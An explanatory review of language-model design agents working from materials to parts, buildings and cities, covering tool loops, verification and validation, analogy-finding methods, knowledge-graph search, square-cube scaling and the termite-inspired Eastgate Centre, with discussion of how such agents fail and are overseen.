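# Language-model agents that design across scales, from materials to buildings and cities: how they fail and how to oversee them

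## What is a design agent, and what does it mean to design across scales?

A design agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools such as simulators or drawing software, and revises its work towards a design goal. Researchers have published design agents that propose new crystals, reshape medical implants, and size the beams and columns of buildings. One group of agents has compared the street networks of cities with the inner structure of metals. Together, such agents could in principle take a design from choosing a material to laying out a city, but those published so far cover only one or two of the steps.

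### From text prediction to a design loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), an article on automating engineering analysis at an aerospace manufacturer, explains the mechanism for mechanical engineers. At each step the model processes its whole context window (its instructions, the user's message and whatever it has written so far) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the rule picks a stop token. Because of the sampling, the same request can lead to different answers.

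That process does not solve the equations for a bending beam, so the model needs tools for such calculations. Developers train models to call a tool when a question needs outside data or a calculation. The model writes the name of a function and its input values. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the function and puts the result back into the context window, where it affects the next tokens. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues adopt a definition based on this behaviour, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *A survey of agentic materials science and engineering* (2026) lists planning, memory and self-reflection alongside tool use.

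Designing a single beam shows how the loop works. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs beams, trusses and simple frames from a request in ordinary language. Suppose a user asks for a beam that rests on a support at each end, spans 12 metres and carries 25 kilonewtons per metre, roughly the weight of two and a half tonnes on every metre.

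The system first plans, using a language model to turn the request into a span, load, supports, material and a first guess at the cross-section. If the request is ambiguous or contradictory, the language model's instructions require it to ask the user instead of guessing. The system then acts on the plan. It checks that the structural model has supports and loads, draws a preview of the geometry and waits for the user to approve it, which guards against misreadings such as taking the span for the total length. After approval, it calls a finite-element program, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves for the forces and movements in each.

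A rule-based checker then compares the results with the building code, which in this system allows such a beam to sag by at most 1/250 of its span, or 48 millimetres here. Say the calculated sag is 58 millimetres, 21% too much. The software writes this violation into a new prompt, with instructions to make the section deeper or choose a stronger grade of material, and not to shrink the section. A rectangular section's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its depth, so a beam about 7% deeper would just meet the limit, ignoring the added weight. The language model revises its proposal, and the finite-element program and the checker run again. The loop ends when no violations remain. If any remain after ten rounds, the system stops, issues a warning and leaves the decision to the user.

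The language model chooses the dimensions in this example, but it never rules on whether they are acceptable. Ordinary deterministic software does that.

Luo and colleagues divided the work among five agents, one each for the parameters, analysis, evaluation, drawings and final report. This is a multi-agent system, in which several design agents with different roles pass results to one another. Dividing the work did not improve compliance by itself. Across 44 test cases, a language model answering a single prompt, one agent with all the tools, and five agents without the repair loop each produced designs that met the code 56.8% of the time. Adding the loop to the five agents raised the figure to 98.6%.

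Using more agents can still help when a problem requires several kinds of knowledge. Choi and Jung (2026), in *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning*, organised 100 agents into discussion groups across ten scientific domains and had them propose crystals. Representatives of each group ran calculations, exchanged evidence with other domains and brought unresolved questions back. Here too, the agents making the proposals received the calculated results. The system found 1.7 times as many stable, unique and novel structures as a single agent running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model. *Agentic material science* (2026), a review of the field, warns that collaboration between agents is not inherently efficient and, without clear protocols, can produce redundant information and conflicting decisions.

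### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish two kinds of check. Verification is checking whether a calculation or drawing is correct and meets its stated specification. Validation is checking whether the model or design behaves as claimed in the real setting where people will use it. The beam loop does verification, because it confirms that a calculated sag is below a limit, within a model in which the beam is flat and perfectly elastic. Validation would mean checking whether a real beam, with cracked concrete and unforeseen loads, sags by the calculated amount.

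In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The agent had 15 simulations to lower the strain in the bends of the stent's struts. To check the results, the researchers rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner and simulated them again. The strain scores changed by at most 0.003. The original stent's score was 0.16, so the agent's best improvement of 32% was far larger than the noise.

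For validation, they tested an earlier design in an independent, more detailed model, which follows the stent as it is crimped onto a balloon and then expanded. The design had lowered the strain by 25% in the simple model, but lowered it by only 14% in the detailed one. At full expansion, the most damaged spot had 63% less damage than in the original design. But the stent also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and facing parts of it touched when it was fully crimped. The simple model leaves out crimping, so rechecking the design in that model could not have revealed either problem. A bench test of a manufactured stent would be stronger validation, because the detailed model is also a simulation.

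### The four design scales

What counts as a realistic test depends on what someone is designing. The table below lists four design scales. Its lengths and lifetimes are order-of-magnitude estimates, and approval rules vary by country and product.

| Design scale | Typical length | Typical lifetime | Governing constraints | Who is affected | Who approves the result today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
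| Molecule or microstructure | Nanometres to about a millimetre | That of the product containing it, from a single use to decades | Stability, defects, feasible synthesis, toxicity | Laboratory and factory workers, then users of the product | The research or product team; a chemicals regulator for some new substances |
| Part | Millimetres to metres | Years to decades | Strength, fatigue, fit, weight, manufacturing limits | Users such as patients or passengers | The manufacturer's responsible engineers; a regulator or certification body for many medical devices and aircraft parts |
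| Building | Metres to hundreds of metres | Often 50 to 100 years | Gravity, wind, earthquake and fire rules; cost; the site | Occupants, neighbours, construction workers | A qualified engineer or architect, then usually a local building authority |
| City | Kilometres to tens of kilometres | Decades for infrastructure, centuries for many street layouts | Land ownership, planning law, transport, utilities, budgets, politics | Current and future residents, businesses, surrounding regions | Planning authorities and elected bodies, often after public consultation |

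Mistakes become harder to undo further down the table. According to *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that design building structures, a programmer can revert and regenerate a faulty program within seconds, whereas an oversight in a structural model can grow unnoticed into an irreversible failure. More people also have a claim to be consulted. A materials team can discard a crystal on its own authority, but a council can rarely move a street without consulting others.

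### Three meanings of "cross-domain" design

A system that works "across domains" may be doing any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The least demanding way to design across scales is to use one model for separate jobs at several scales. This already happens. GPT-6 Astra redesigned the stent in Starostina and colleagues' study and proposed crystals as the single-agent comparison in Choi and Jung's. Jiang and colleagues ran general coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, on structural design tasks for buildings. Nothing passes between such jobs, so an error in the stent design would not affect the crystals, or vice versa.

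An agent can also take a design principle from one field or scale and apply it in another by analogy. The field that supplies the principle is the source, and the field that receives it is the target. Structure mapping, a theory of analogy, holds that the source and target should match in the relations between objects, not in the objects' own attributes. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still lists large-scale synthesis between disciplines among the future prospects for AI in science.

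Research prototypes now attempt design across scales in a limited way. *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* (Wang, Marom and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that have access to more than 300 scientific tools and work without a central planner. Each agent publishes its results and requests for data it lacks, and other agents take up the requests their tools can meet. One investigation looked for patterns of resonance shared by biology, engineered materials and music. Another produced a formal analogy between city streets and the boundaries between grains in a metal, but it did not produce a plan for any city.

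The most ambitious meaning is chaining, in which a result at one scale becomes the specification for the next. An agent might design a concrete mix and pass its stiffness to a second agent that sizes the beams. The depth of the beams would help set the height of each storey, and the building's height would enter a district plan as a limit on density or daylight.

Chains of this kind exist within a single scale, such as that of one structure. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), one agent breaks a building into floor plans, others place the beams, slabs and columns, and others add supports and loads. The system then writes a script for a commercial analysis program. *StructureClaw* (2026) treats structural engineering requests in general as chains of interdependent results, from the interpreted requirements through the solver's output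 to the code check and the report.

There are few examples of agents that design across scales. The closest is probably ChatMetamaterials, from *Generative metamaterials based on large language models* (2026), which turns descriptions into metamaterials (materials whose properties come from their internal architecture) and products that use them. *Multi-agent coordination of data-driven and physics-based models for automated design* (2026) uses a language model to coordinate the design of ultra-high-performance concrete beams, but the published summary doesn't mention designing the concrete itself.

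Reviews of materials research also describe this gap. *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (2026) finds that most existing tools remain tied to one length or time scale, and counts joining scales among the most pressing open challenges. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that language models do not seamlessly integrate data from multiple scales. Both reviews cover only materials, and a chain that continues through parts and buildings to a city remains a proposal.

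### What happens to the handovers between specialists

No published system appears to combine a shared model, borrowed ideas and a chain across all four scales. We can therefore only infer what such a system would do from its components, but one risk is fairly easy to see.

In a conventional project, a structural engineer who receives a stiffness figure from a materials engineer may ask how old the test specimens were or whether the figure holds in summer heat. The structural engineer has a reason to ask, because they will have to defend a design that relies on the figure. When one system does both jobs, the figure can pass from one step to the next in a data file without anyone having to accept it.

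Agents already make assumptions that would merit such questions. In *Agentic inverse design of spatially programmed materials* (2026), an agent worked out a recipe of ion beams that would reproduce a hand-drawn profile inside a material. The agent itself chose 10% as the acceptable error. That may have been sensible for the task, but if the material were then used in a part, later designers would inherit the tolerance and might never learn that an agent had chosen it.

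Automatic checks between agents can replace part of a human handover. The system in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the number of bays in a construction plan with the number in the original problem analysis, and the number of construction steps with the number of storeys. These checks would catch a missing storey, but they would miss a stiffness value that holds only at room temperature, because both agents would have the same value.

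Using a second language model as the reviewer is a doubtful remedy. Jiang and colleagues normally let a physics engine decide whether to accept a building design. When they had a language model decide instead, with everything else unchanged, 58.43% of the accepted designs failed to comply. A proposer and reviewer that run on the same model may also share gaps in knowledge.

Combining the three kinds of cross-domain work would make this worse. A borrowed idea carries assumptions from its source field. A chain turns the result into a specification, which agents at later steps try to meet and have little reason to question. And when the same model does every step, none of the work draws on different training or professional habits.

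There is also a good case for using a single system across scales, because handovers between people lose information too. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes mechanical design as a field of fragmented tools and data silos, in which the original intent of a design gets partly lost. Luo and colleagues point out that engineers easily introduce errors when they retype data from one program into another. A single system could update every later step when an earlier one changes, so that a revised material property reaches the beam calculation and the drawings on the same day. It could also find links that specialists miss because they read different journals and use different words for similar things. Choi and Jung report gains from exchanging evidence between domains, which lends this some support at the scale of materials.

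It is hard to say which effect is larger, because none of these studies measured how often human handovers catch a bad assumption or how often they create one.

The aerospace work is a small example of this trade-off. The agent that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested coped with unexpected changes in file format, units, naming and method, and gave correct results in all ten runs. A conventional script would have broken on the same files. The agent saves engineers tedious work, but when a script breaks, someone has to open the file and find out what changed. The researchers kept engineers in charge of reviewing the plan and signing off the output, and they caution that removing the mundane tasks can leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role.

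## How does a language model carry an idea from one field to another?

To borrow an idea from another field, a design agent has to find something that the two fields share. Published agents look for it in four main ways. Some list the objects and relations in a problem, then search for other fields with similar relations. Some trace paths through a knowledge graph, which is a network of concepts with labelled relations between them. Others turn a metaphor into rules for drawing a building, or the name of a biological material into code for a 3D shape. (The agents that compared streets with grain boundaries took a different route, through shared features and grammars.)

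Searching by relations has been tested in the most detail. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) found in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* that it produces far more varied ideas than ordinary prompting, although people judged fewer of those ideas reasonable.

### Structure mapping

Shen and colleagues use definitions from structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. An object is anything that functions as a whole at the level under discussion, such as a planet or a column. An attribute describes a single object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in ATTRACTS(sun, planet).

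Only relations carry over in an analogy. The solar system works as a model of the simple textbook atom because electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Attributes such as the sun's yellow colour don't carry over, because they rarely explain how a system works. Planets orbit the sun because of its pull on them, regardless of its colour. Gentner also proposed that people prefer to carry over relations that form a connected system, especially one that includes causes, rather than isolated matches.

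The same notation works for design. *Bioinspired123D* (Luu and Buehler, 2026) gives the example of the mantis shrimp's club, in which each layer of fibres lies at an angle to the one below. This twisted stack helps make the club exceptionally resistant to impact, and similar layering in bone helps deflect cracks. Suppose an engineer wants to use the idea in a carbon-fibre panel.

| Element | Mantis shrimp club (source) | Carbon-fibre panel (target) | Carries over? |
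|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Layer of chitin fibres | Sheet of carbon fibres | Matched by role |
| Object | Crack in the club | Crack in the panel | Matched by role |
| Attribute | CHITIN(layer) | None | No |
| Attribute | MICROSCOPIC(layer) | None | No |
| Relation | ROTATED(layer, layer below) | ROTATED(sheet, sheet below) | Yes |
| Relation | DEFLECTS(layers, crack) | DEFLECTS(sheets, crack) | Yes |
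| Cause | CAUSES(ROTATED, DEFLECTS) | CAUSES(ROTATED, DEFLECTS) | Yes, as a hypothesis |

The last row is the design idea, because it gives the engineer a reason to copy the twist, but it is also the row most likely to be wrong. If the resin between the carbon sheets splits before the crack turns, the twist will not protect the panel, even though every other row still matches. The mapping also leaves out the size of the layers, which may matter.

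### Extracting relations and searching other fields

Shen and colleagues turned structure mapping into a procedure with two calls to a language model. In the extraction call, the model lists the objects in a research problem, their functions, and the relations between the objects, then proposes analogies to other fields. The prompt tells the model to match objects by functions such as "delivers payload" rather than properties such as "is liquid". An analogy may cover only some of the problem's relations.

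For a drug delivery problem, the model proposed an analogy with a leaking underground storage tank. An implant that releases a cancer drug corresponds to the tank, the drug to the contaminant, and healthy tissue to the water supplies that need protection. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance into an uneven medium. The substance forms a concentration gradient as it spreads, and other processes carry some of it away.

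In the search call, the model receives the problem and the analogy and has to find an existing method in the other field. Here it found a groundwater program that predicts how contamination spreads from a source. A researcher could then try similar equations on the drug. The whole procedure costs about two cents per problem.

The analogy procedure is meant to counter mode collapse, the tendency of a language model to give much the same few answers however often someone asks. Shen and colleagues measured this on 50 biomedical research problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the procedure with two simpler baselines: a plain prompt that just asked for a solution, and a cross-field prompt that had the model name other fields and then look for solutions in them, without constructing an analogy. Each model gave 50 answers per problem with each method, making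 150 answers per problem and method across the three models.

| Method | Effective number of different solutions among 150 | Share of solutions rated novel, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.8 | 1.6% to 8.8% |
| Cross-field prompt | 8.3 | 21.6% to 37.9% |
| Analogy | About 16 | 50.4% to 68.8% |

The effective number is the Vendi score, which adds little for answers that are close in meaning. Diversity was 173% higher than with the plain prompt and 90% higher than with the cross-field prompt. More than half of the baseline solutions had a unique title, so much of their apparent variety was in the wording. Telling the models to look in other fields barely widened the search, as both baselines named only seven or eight different fields in 150 attempts.

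The novelty figures are less certain, because another language model did the rating. It read up to ten related papers and decided whether anyone had already applied the proposed method to the problem. Shen and colleagues tested this rater on 98 ideas that experts had already scored, and its yes-or-no verdicts matched the experts' average score 63% of the time. Pairs of experts matched each other 57% of the time, so the rater was about as reliable as a single expert, but neither was very reliable.

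Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of solutions, one from the analogy procedure and one from the cross-field prompt, with two researchers judging each pair. They also found the analogy-based solution more novel, in 78% of comparisons. But they considered only 67% of the analogy-based solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of those from the cross-field prompt. They agreed only slightly more often than chance about which analogy-based solutions were reasonable, which suggests that ideas from distant fields are hard to judge from a written description.

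The choice of problems probably favoured the method. All 50 came from papers in which an analogy with another field had already led to a breakthrough. The researchers had a model remove hints about the other field from the problem statements, but every problem still had a useful analogy to find, which an ordinary design problem may not have.

#### Four implemented solutions

Shen and colleagues also had a coding agent implement one promising solution for each of four biomedical problems:

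- **Cells' responses to drugs.** Existing models predicted the average response and missed the variation between cells. The system compared cells to consumers, who react differently to the same economic policy, and borrowed finite mixture models, which treat a population as a blend of subgroups. Adding this method to an existing model cut the error in the predicted spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13, with little loss of accuracy on the average. Used alone, the borrowed method was much worse at predicting the average.
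- **Signals between cells.** The system compared a cell to a radio receiver that has to pick out a transmission from background noise. The resulting signal-to-noise method beat all 14 published baselines on one of two accuracy measures and was competitive on the other.
- **Links between brain hemispheres.** An analogy with traffic in communication networks led to a statistical method for separating one hemisphere's influence from the other's own rhythm. Its results correlated at 0.73 with those of the published method. It predicted the decisions of mice about equally well, so it was an alternative rather than an advance.
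- **Properties of short DNA and RNA strands.** Chess programs assign a piece a different value on each square, and the system applied this to pieces of a genetic sequence. The new features improved a simple model on five of six datasets with one way of dividing the data, and on all six with another. Combined with existing features, they equalled or narrowly beat the best published score on two of the six.

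These results are real but do not give a success rate, because the researchers implemented only one promising solution per problem. They acknowledge that not every analogy leads to a feasible solution, that judging feasibility remains a bottleneck, and that the restriction to biomedicine is a limitation.

All four borrowed ideas are also methods for analysing data, so the procedure's success with them is fairly weak evidence that it would work for physical designs such as a panel or a building. A mixture model works the same way on numbers that describe consumers or cells, but the performance of a twisted stack of fibres depends on the strength of the fibres and of whatever holds them together.

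### Tracing paths through a knowledge graph

Knowledge-graph agents start from the literature instead of a single problem. Markus Buehler, an engineer at MIT, converted 1,000 papers on biological materials into a graph, according to MIT News' *Graph-based AI model maps the future of innovation*. Ghafarollahi and Buehler (2024) then had several agents reason over a graph of this kind in *SciAgents*. The system samples paths between concepts and bases hypotheses on them.

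*GRAPHAGENTS* (Stewart, Hage and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a search for a replacement for PFAS, a family of very durable fluorine-based chemicals, in biomedical tubing. A language model first read thousands of papers and tens of thousands of abstracts and extracted short statements such as "microstructure affects tensile strength". Software joined the statements into two graphs, one about PFAS and a broader one about material properties, and merged concepts with nearly identical meanings. The broader graph has about 315,000 concepts and 774,000 relations.

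Five agents then worked in sequence. A planner split the question into parts, and an evidence agent answered each part using the PFAS papers. An evaluator picked out the required properties, including a friction coefficient of 0.1 to 0.3 and thermal stability at 250 to 400°C. A path-finding agent found the concept closest to each requirement in the broader graph and the shortest paths between those concepts. Finally, an engineer agent read the relations along the paths and wrote a proposal.

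One path ran from tensile strength through microstructure to temperature stability. The engineer agent used it to justify adding cellulose nanofibres to polylactic acid, a biodegradable plastic, arguing that the fibres would change the microstructure and so improve both properties. It also proposed a thin coating to reduce friction.

The printed output shows that requirements can lose meaning in the transfer. The system matched the heat requirement to a concept called "temperature stability" and dropped the numbers. The proposed material has an expected melting point of 180°C, well below the 250 to 400°C that the evaluator had specified. The system also reduced a long requirement about surviving sterilisation to "biological durability".

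The path-finding agent also ignores the direction and type of each relation. One of its paths connects temperature stability to biological durability through perovskite solar cells, which are on the path because they *lack* temperature stability. The engineer agent contradicted the graph, in which high-temperature treatment reduces mechanical properties. It claimed in its proposal that such treatment would improve durability while maintaining those properties.

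A path shows that someone has connected each concept to the next, but not that two systems share a set of relations, which Gentner requires of an analogy. The agents' proposal also depends heavily on how the paths are chosen. When Stewart and colleagues used five short paths per pair instead of one, the agents proposed polyurethane with cellulose crystals and alumina. A search that followed each branch deeper led to plant or shell polymers with carbon nanotubes. When the user required every path to pass through silk, the agents proposed a silk composite.

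To test what the graph contributed, Stewart and colleagues removed agents one by one and had GPT-5 score the outputs for a single prompt without being told which system had produced them. The full system and the language model alone both scored 7 for novelty, but the full system scored 8 for using outside information and 7 for citing sources, while the model alone scored 1 on each. In this small test, the graph made ideas easier to trace but no more original. Stewart and colleagues present the materials as illustrations that still need laboratory tests.

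Graph-PReFLexOR moves the graph into the model's reasoning. *In-situ graph reasoning and knowledge expansion using Graph-PReFLexOR* (Buehler, 2025) introduced the approach, and *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination* (Pal, Sourav and colleagues, 2026) developed it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. The models in both papers first explore possible mechanisms, then write out a graph of concepts and relations, extract a pattern from it, and use the pattern to form a hypothesis.

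On 100 open-ended questions about materials and mechanics, these models scored 40 to 65% higher than the models they started from, and their answers were two to three times as diverse in meaning. As with GraphAgents, the largest gains were in traceability. Letting the model expand its graph for longer mostly produced new combinations of distant concepts within the same bounded range of ideas. More computing time may therefore help an agent connect ideas within its existing range without widening that range.

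### From metaphor to building form

Architects often begin with a metaphor instead of a precise specification. *Generalist Generative Agent* (2025), a conference paper from ETH Zurich, describes agents that interpret a metaphor, turn it into a design task, and write a procedural 3D model, which is a program that builds a shape from rules. Changing a number in the program changes the shape.

An agent given the metaphor of a library as a forest (an example not taken from the paper) might interpret a forest as many trunks holding up a canopy that filters the light. The design task would then be a reading hall with slender columns and scattered daylight. The rules might place columns at irregular intervals, split each one into branches at two-thirds of its height, extend the branches until they meet, and leave openings between them. The relations SUPPORTS(trunk, canopy) and FILTERS(canopy, light)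 carry over to the building, but GREEN(canopy) does not.

The ETH agents produced 1,000 designs and 4,000 images from 20 metaphors, an average of 50 designs per metaphor. This variety is useful early on, when an architect wants several readings of a vague idea. However, the designs are conceptual models. In the forest example, the rules make the branches look as if they support the roof, but an engineer would still have to calculate whether they do.

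### From a biological material to a printed shape

In Luu and Buehler's system, a user can enter just the name of a biological material, such as "horse hoof wall". A language model with specialist training in biological materials turns the name into a short design prompt, in this case "tubular structure with gradient porosity". A smaller model then writes a Python script that builds the structure in Blender, an open-source 3D program.

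Blender runs the script and draws the result. If the script fails, a repair agent fixes it. If it runs, a model that can read images compares the picture with the prompt and looks for faults such as floating pieces. A refinement agent then revises the script, up to four times. For the hoof, the final shape had tubes whose size changed from one side to the other, although the training data contained no graded structures. Luu and Buehler exported and 3D-printed a selection of the system's designs.

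People graded each picture from 0 to 1 on a benchmark of 320 prompts. The original small model scored 0. Training it on about 4,600 scripts and giving it access to relevant examples raised the score to 0.60. With the image-reading critic, the system scored 0.77 on the best picture from each run and 0.69 on the last. The critic sometimes rejected a good design, and the next revision made it worse.

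All of these scores measure appearance. Biologists think the tubes in a hoof help it absorb energy and steer cracks along preferred paths. Luu and Buehler's system reproduces the arrangement of the tubes, but nobody has shown that the printed plastic steers cracks in the same way. In the notation of the mantis shrimp example, the system has copied the ROTATED row, but the CAUSES row is untested. The researchers leave mechanical analysis and automatic checks of a printer's limits to future work.

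### Do models match relations or surface likeness?

Researchers disagree about whether these systems find shared relations or just similar words. Part of the dispute is about search tools. Many systems look for related ideas by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In *Toward Auto-Research*, Wang and Luan (2026) argue that this favours papers that share vocabulary. In their example, "mechanism" means a step in a solver in a paper on circuits and a way of transforming image features in another paper. An embedding can place the two close together even though they describe unrelated things. GraphAgents made a similar error when it reduced the sterilisation requirement to "biological durability".

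Wang and Luan propose checking the relations explicitly. A method in one paper has to correspond to a method in the other, "solves" has to correspond to "solves", and a chain of such relations has to make sense after the transfer. Their filter cut the number of cross-field candidates by a factor of about 17, which suggests that most matches that look promising on the surface share little structure, at least by these criteria. But the last check still relies on a language model's judgement, so confusion over words could return there.

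The other part of the dispute is about the language models themselves, and the experimental results are mixed. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the abstract analogy puzzles they tested. Sam Musker and colleagues reported in 2025 that advanced models matched people on many tasks that involve transferring structure between sets of words, but reacted differently from people to some distracting changes in meaning. Chengwei Qin and colleagues asked models to recall relevant examples before solving a problem, and found that irrelevant examples sometimes helped just as much and that it mattered more whether the examples were correct.

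Shen and colleagues cite all three studies as signs of a latent ability to reason by analogy. But Qin's result raises a doubt about their own experiment, because a prompt that mentions analogies can help for reasons unrelated to the analogy. They did not test the models with a deliberately scrambled mapping, so it is hard to tell whether the shared relations made the answers more diverse or whether prompting the models to consider unfamiliar fields would have been enough. On structural depth, the measure closest to Gentner's theory, the analogies scored about the same as those in the baseline answers, and human raters did not agree with one another.

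Pal and colleagues found some evidence that their models do use the graphs they write out. In the models' internal activity, the structured reasoning matched the final answer more closely than it did in the models they started from. But a model can use a graph consistently even when the relations in it are wrong.

MIT News makes a stronger claim about Buehler's earlier graph, that its relations show the AI "isn't simply drawing analogies" but reasoning more deeply. The examples in the article do not really support this. In one, the model drew on Wassily Kandinsky's painting *Composition VII* to propose a composite made with mycelium, the root-like threads of fungi. Buehler describes the material as having "a balance of chaos and order", which is a property of the whole object and so an attribute in Gentner's sense. This description does not match parts of the painting to parts of the material,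 or identify what one part does to another.

An engineer can use a model's suggestion without knowing how the model arrived at it, if the mapping between the two fields is explicit. The claim that rotated layers deflect cracks in a carbon-fibre panel is specific enough to test, while "a balance of chaos and order" is too vague.

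## When does a design idea survive a change of scale?

A design idea survives a change of scale when the forces and processes that make it work still dominate at the new size. Copying a shape does not guarantee this. Matching relations such as ROTATED(layer, layer below) does not guarantee it either, because they contain no lengths, weights or times.

### Geometric similarity and the square-cube law

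Two objects are geometrically similar if one is an exact enlargement of the other. Doubling every length multiplies every area by four and the volume by eight, an example of the square-cube law. If the material stays the same, the larger copy weighs eight times as much, but its supports have only four times the cross-section, so the stress in them (the force per unit area) doubles.

Galileo published this argument in 1638. He wrote that "the large machine is not proportionately stronger than the small", as translated in the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Scaling*. According to *Galileo Among the Giants* (2023), he illustrated the point with a thigh bone of normal size and another three times as long, which had to be broader and thicker to carry a giant.

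The same law can also help a designer who wants a steady temperature, because a large object has less surface for its volume and so gains and loses heat more slowly.

### A bone-inspired lattice at four sizes

The spongy bone near a joint is a lattice of thin struts, many of which line up with the loads they usually carry. Suppose a design agent borrows this pattern for a concrete structure. A vertical strut's own weight puts it under a stress of density × gravity × height, and ordinary concrete has a density of about 2,400 kg/m³. Heat crosses a solid piece in roughly its thickness squared divided by its thermal diffusivity, which is about 10⁻⁶ m²/s for concrete.

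| Size | Self-weight stress at the base of a lattice this tall | Time for heat to cross solid concrete this thick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 235 Pa | 100 seconds |
| 1 m | 24 kPa | 12 days |
| 10 m | 235 kPa | 3 years |
| 100 m | 2.4 MPa | About 320 years |

The holes in the lattice don't change the stress figures, because they remove both weight and the area that carries it. For the same reason, thickening every strut equally would not help. An engineer would have to taper the structure towards the top or use a lighter material.

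Ordinary concrete crushes at around 30 MPa, so even the 100-metre lattice would not be crushed by its own weight. It would probably fail in some other way first.

**Bending.** Bone lattices also have horizontal struts. If a strut has a square cross-section, is ten times as long as it is thick, and rests on a support at each end, its own weight causes a tensile stress of 7.5 × density × gravity × length on its underside. That is about 1.8 kPa for a strut 1 cm long and 1.8 MPa for one 10 metres long. Plain concrete cracks in tension at roughly 2 to 4 MPa, so the longer strut would use much of its tensile strength supporting itself, before it carried a floor.

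**Buckling.** A slender column can bow sideways and collapse long before its material crushes. The stress at which this happens depends on the material's stiffness and the column's slenderness. Enlarging the column in proportion changes neither, but it increases the stress from the column's own weight. A free-standing concrete column 100 times as tall as it is thick would stand easily at 1 metre but buckle under its own weight at about 60 metres, at roughly a twentieth of the crushing stress.

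**Manufacturing tolerance** is a bigger problem for the small version. A 1 mm strut printed 0.1 mm too thin loses about a third of its bending stiffness, while a 1-metre strut in a building made 10 mm too thin loses only about 4%.

**Joints.** A printer can make a small lattice in one piece, but a contractor would have to assemble a large one from separate parts, with connections that can slip, crack or let in water. The designer can't learn how to make those connections from the bone. Stacking more small cells avoids the thick struts, but a 100-metre cube would need a trillion 1 cm cells.

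Heat causes a different problem if the lattice is also meant to store coolness from the night. At a depth of 17 cm in this concrete, the daily temperature swing is a little over a third of the swing at the surface. The temperature in the middle of a 1-metre strut would barely change overnight.

### Dimensionless numbers

Engineers compare systems of different sizes using dimensionless numbers, which are ratios whose units cancel out. One is self-weight stress divided by crushing strength. For the concrete lattice, it rises from about 0.000008 at 1 cm to 0.08 at 100 metres, so weight is irrelevant at the smaller size but matters a good deal at the larger. The Fourier number is the ratio of the time available to the time heat needs to spread. The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid, and engineers use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent.

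Two systems of different sizes behave in the same way if they have the same shape, obey the same equations, and match in all the relevant dimensionless numbers. A small model can therefore stand in for a large structure. For example, soil engineers test models in a centrifuge, where a 1-metre model slope at 100 times normal gravity has the same self-weight stress as a 100-metre slope.

A model often can't match every number at once, so the designer has to know which ones matter for the question. Heat would cross that 1-metre model 10,000 times faster than it crosses the slope, so the model would be a poor guide to freezing, though a good one to collapse.

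### What has to match

For a borrowed idea to work at a new scale, five things should match, or the designer should know how to compensate for any that don't. The table applies these five criteria to the bone lattice.

| What has to match | Bone | Building-sized concrete lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Governing equations | Elastic solid under moderate loads | Much the same, until the concrete cracks |
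| Dominant forces | Muscles, walking and impacts | Self-weight, wind and earthquakes |
| Boundary conditions (what happens at the edges) | Enclosed in a hard shell of denser bone | Stands on soil, exposed to weather |
| Time scale | Living cells rebuild it over months | Stands for decades without repairing itself |
| Objective | Strong and light enough to move | Safe in a fire, affordable, easy to inspect |

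Only the governing equations nearly match across scales. Aligning struts with loads may still be useful, but the engineer would have to work out the loads, thicknesses and connections again.

### Eastgate and the termite mound

The Eastgate Centre in Harare is probably the best-known building modeled on a structure that animals build. Its architect, Mick Pearce, wanted an office and shopping complex that needed no conventional air conditioning. According to the Nautilus article *The Termite and the Architect* (2013), he drew on a theory of termite mounds that the Swiss entomologist Martin Lüscher popularized in 1961. Lüscher thought the colony's heat made air rise through the mound, where it cooled and exchanged gases with the air outside.

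*What Termites Can Teach Engineers*, from the engineering society ASME, describes the finished building. Fans blow cool air through ducts under each floor, past concrete blocks with protruding teeth. The blocks cool at night and chill the incoming air by day, and the warmed air leaves through a central atrium and 48 chimneys. The teeth give the blocks a large surface area, so more of the concrete can cool in a single night. Harare's temperature swings by about 10°C a day, so the nights are cool enough for this to work.

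Eastgate cost 10% less to build than a similar air-conditioned building and saved $3.5 million in energy over its first five years. It is less comfortable for several weeks a year, when offices can reach 27 or 28°C at the end of the day.

The theory behind it has held up less well. The biologist Scott Turner measured gas exchange in nearly 50 mounds and concluded that wind, not the colony's heat, ventilated them. According to Ethical Markets' *No A/C?*, Turner and the engineer Rupert Soar argued in 2008 that Pearce had relied on mistaken assumptions, because there was no solid evidence that termites regulate the temperature of their nests.

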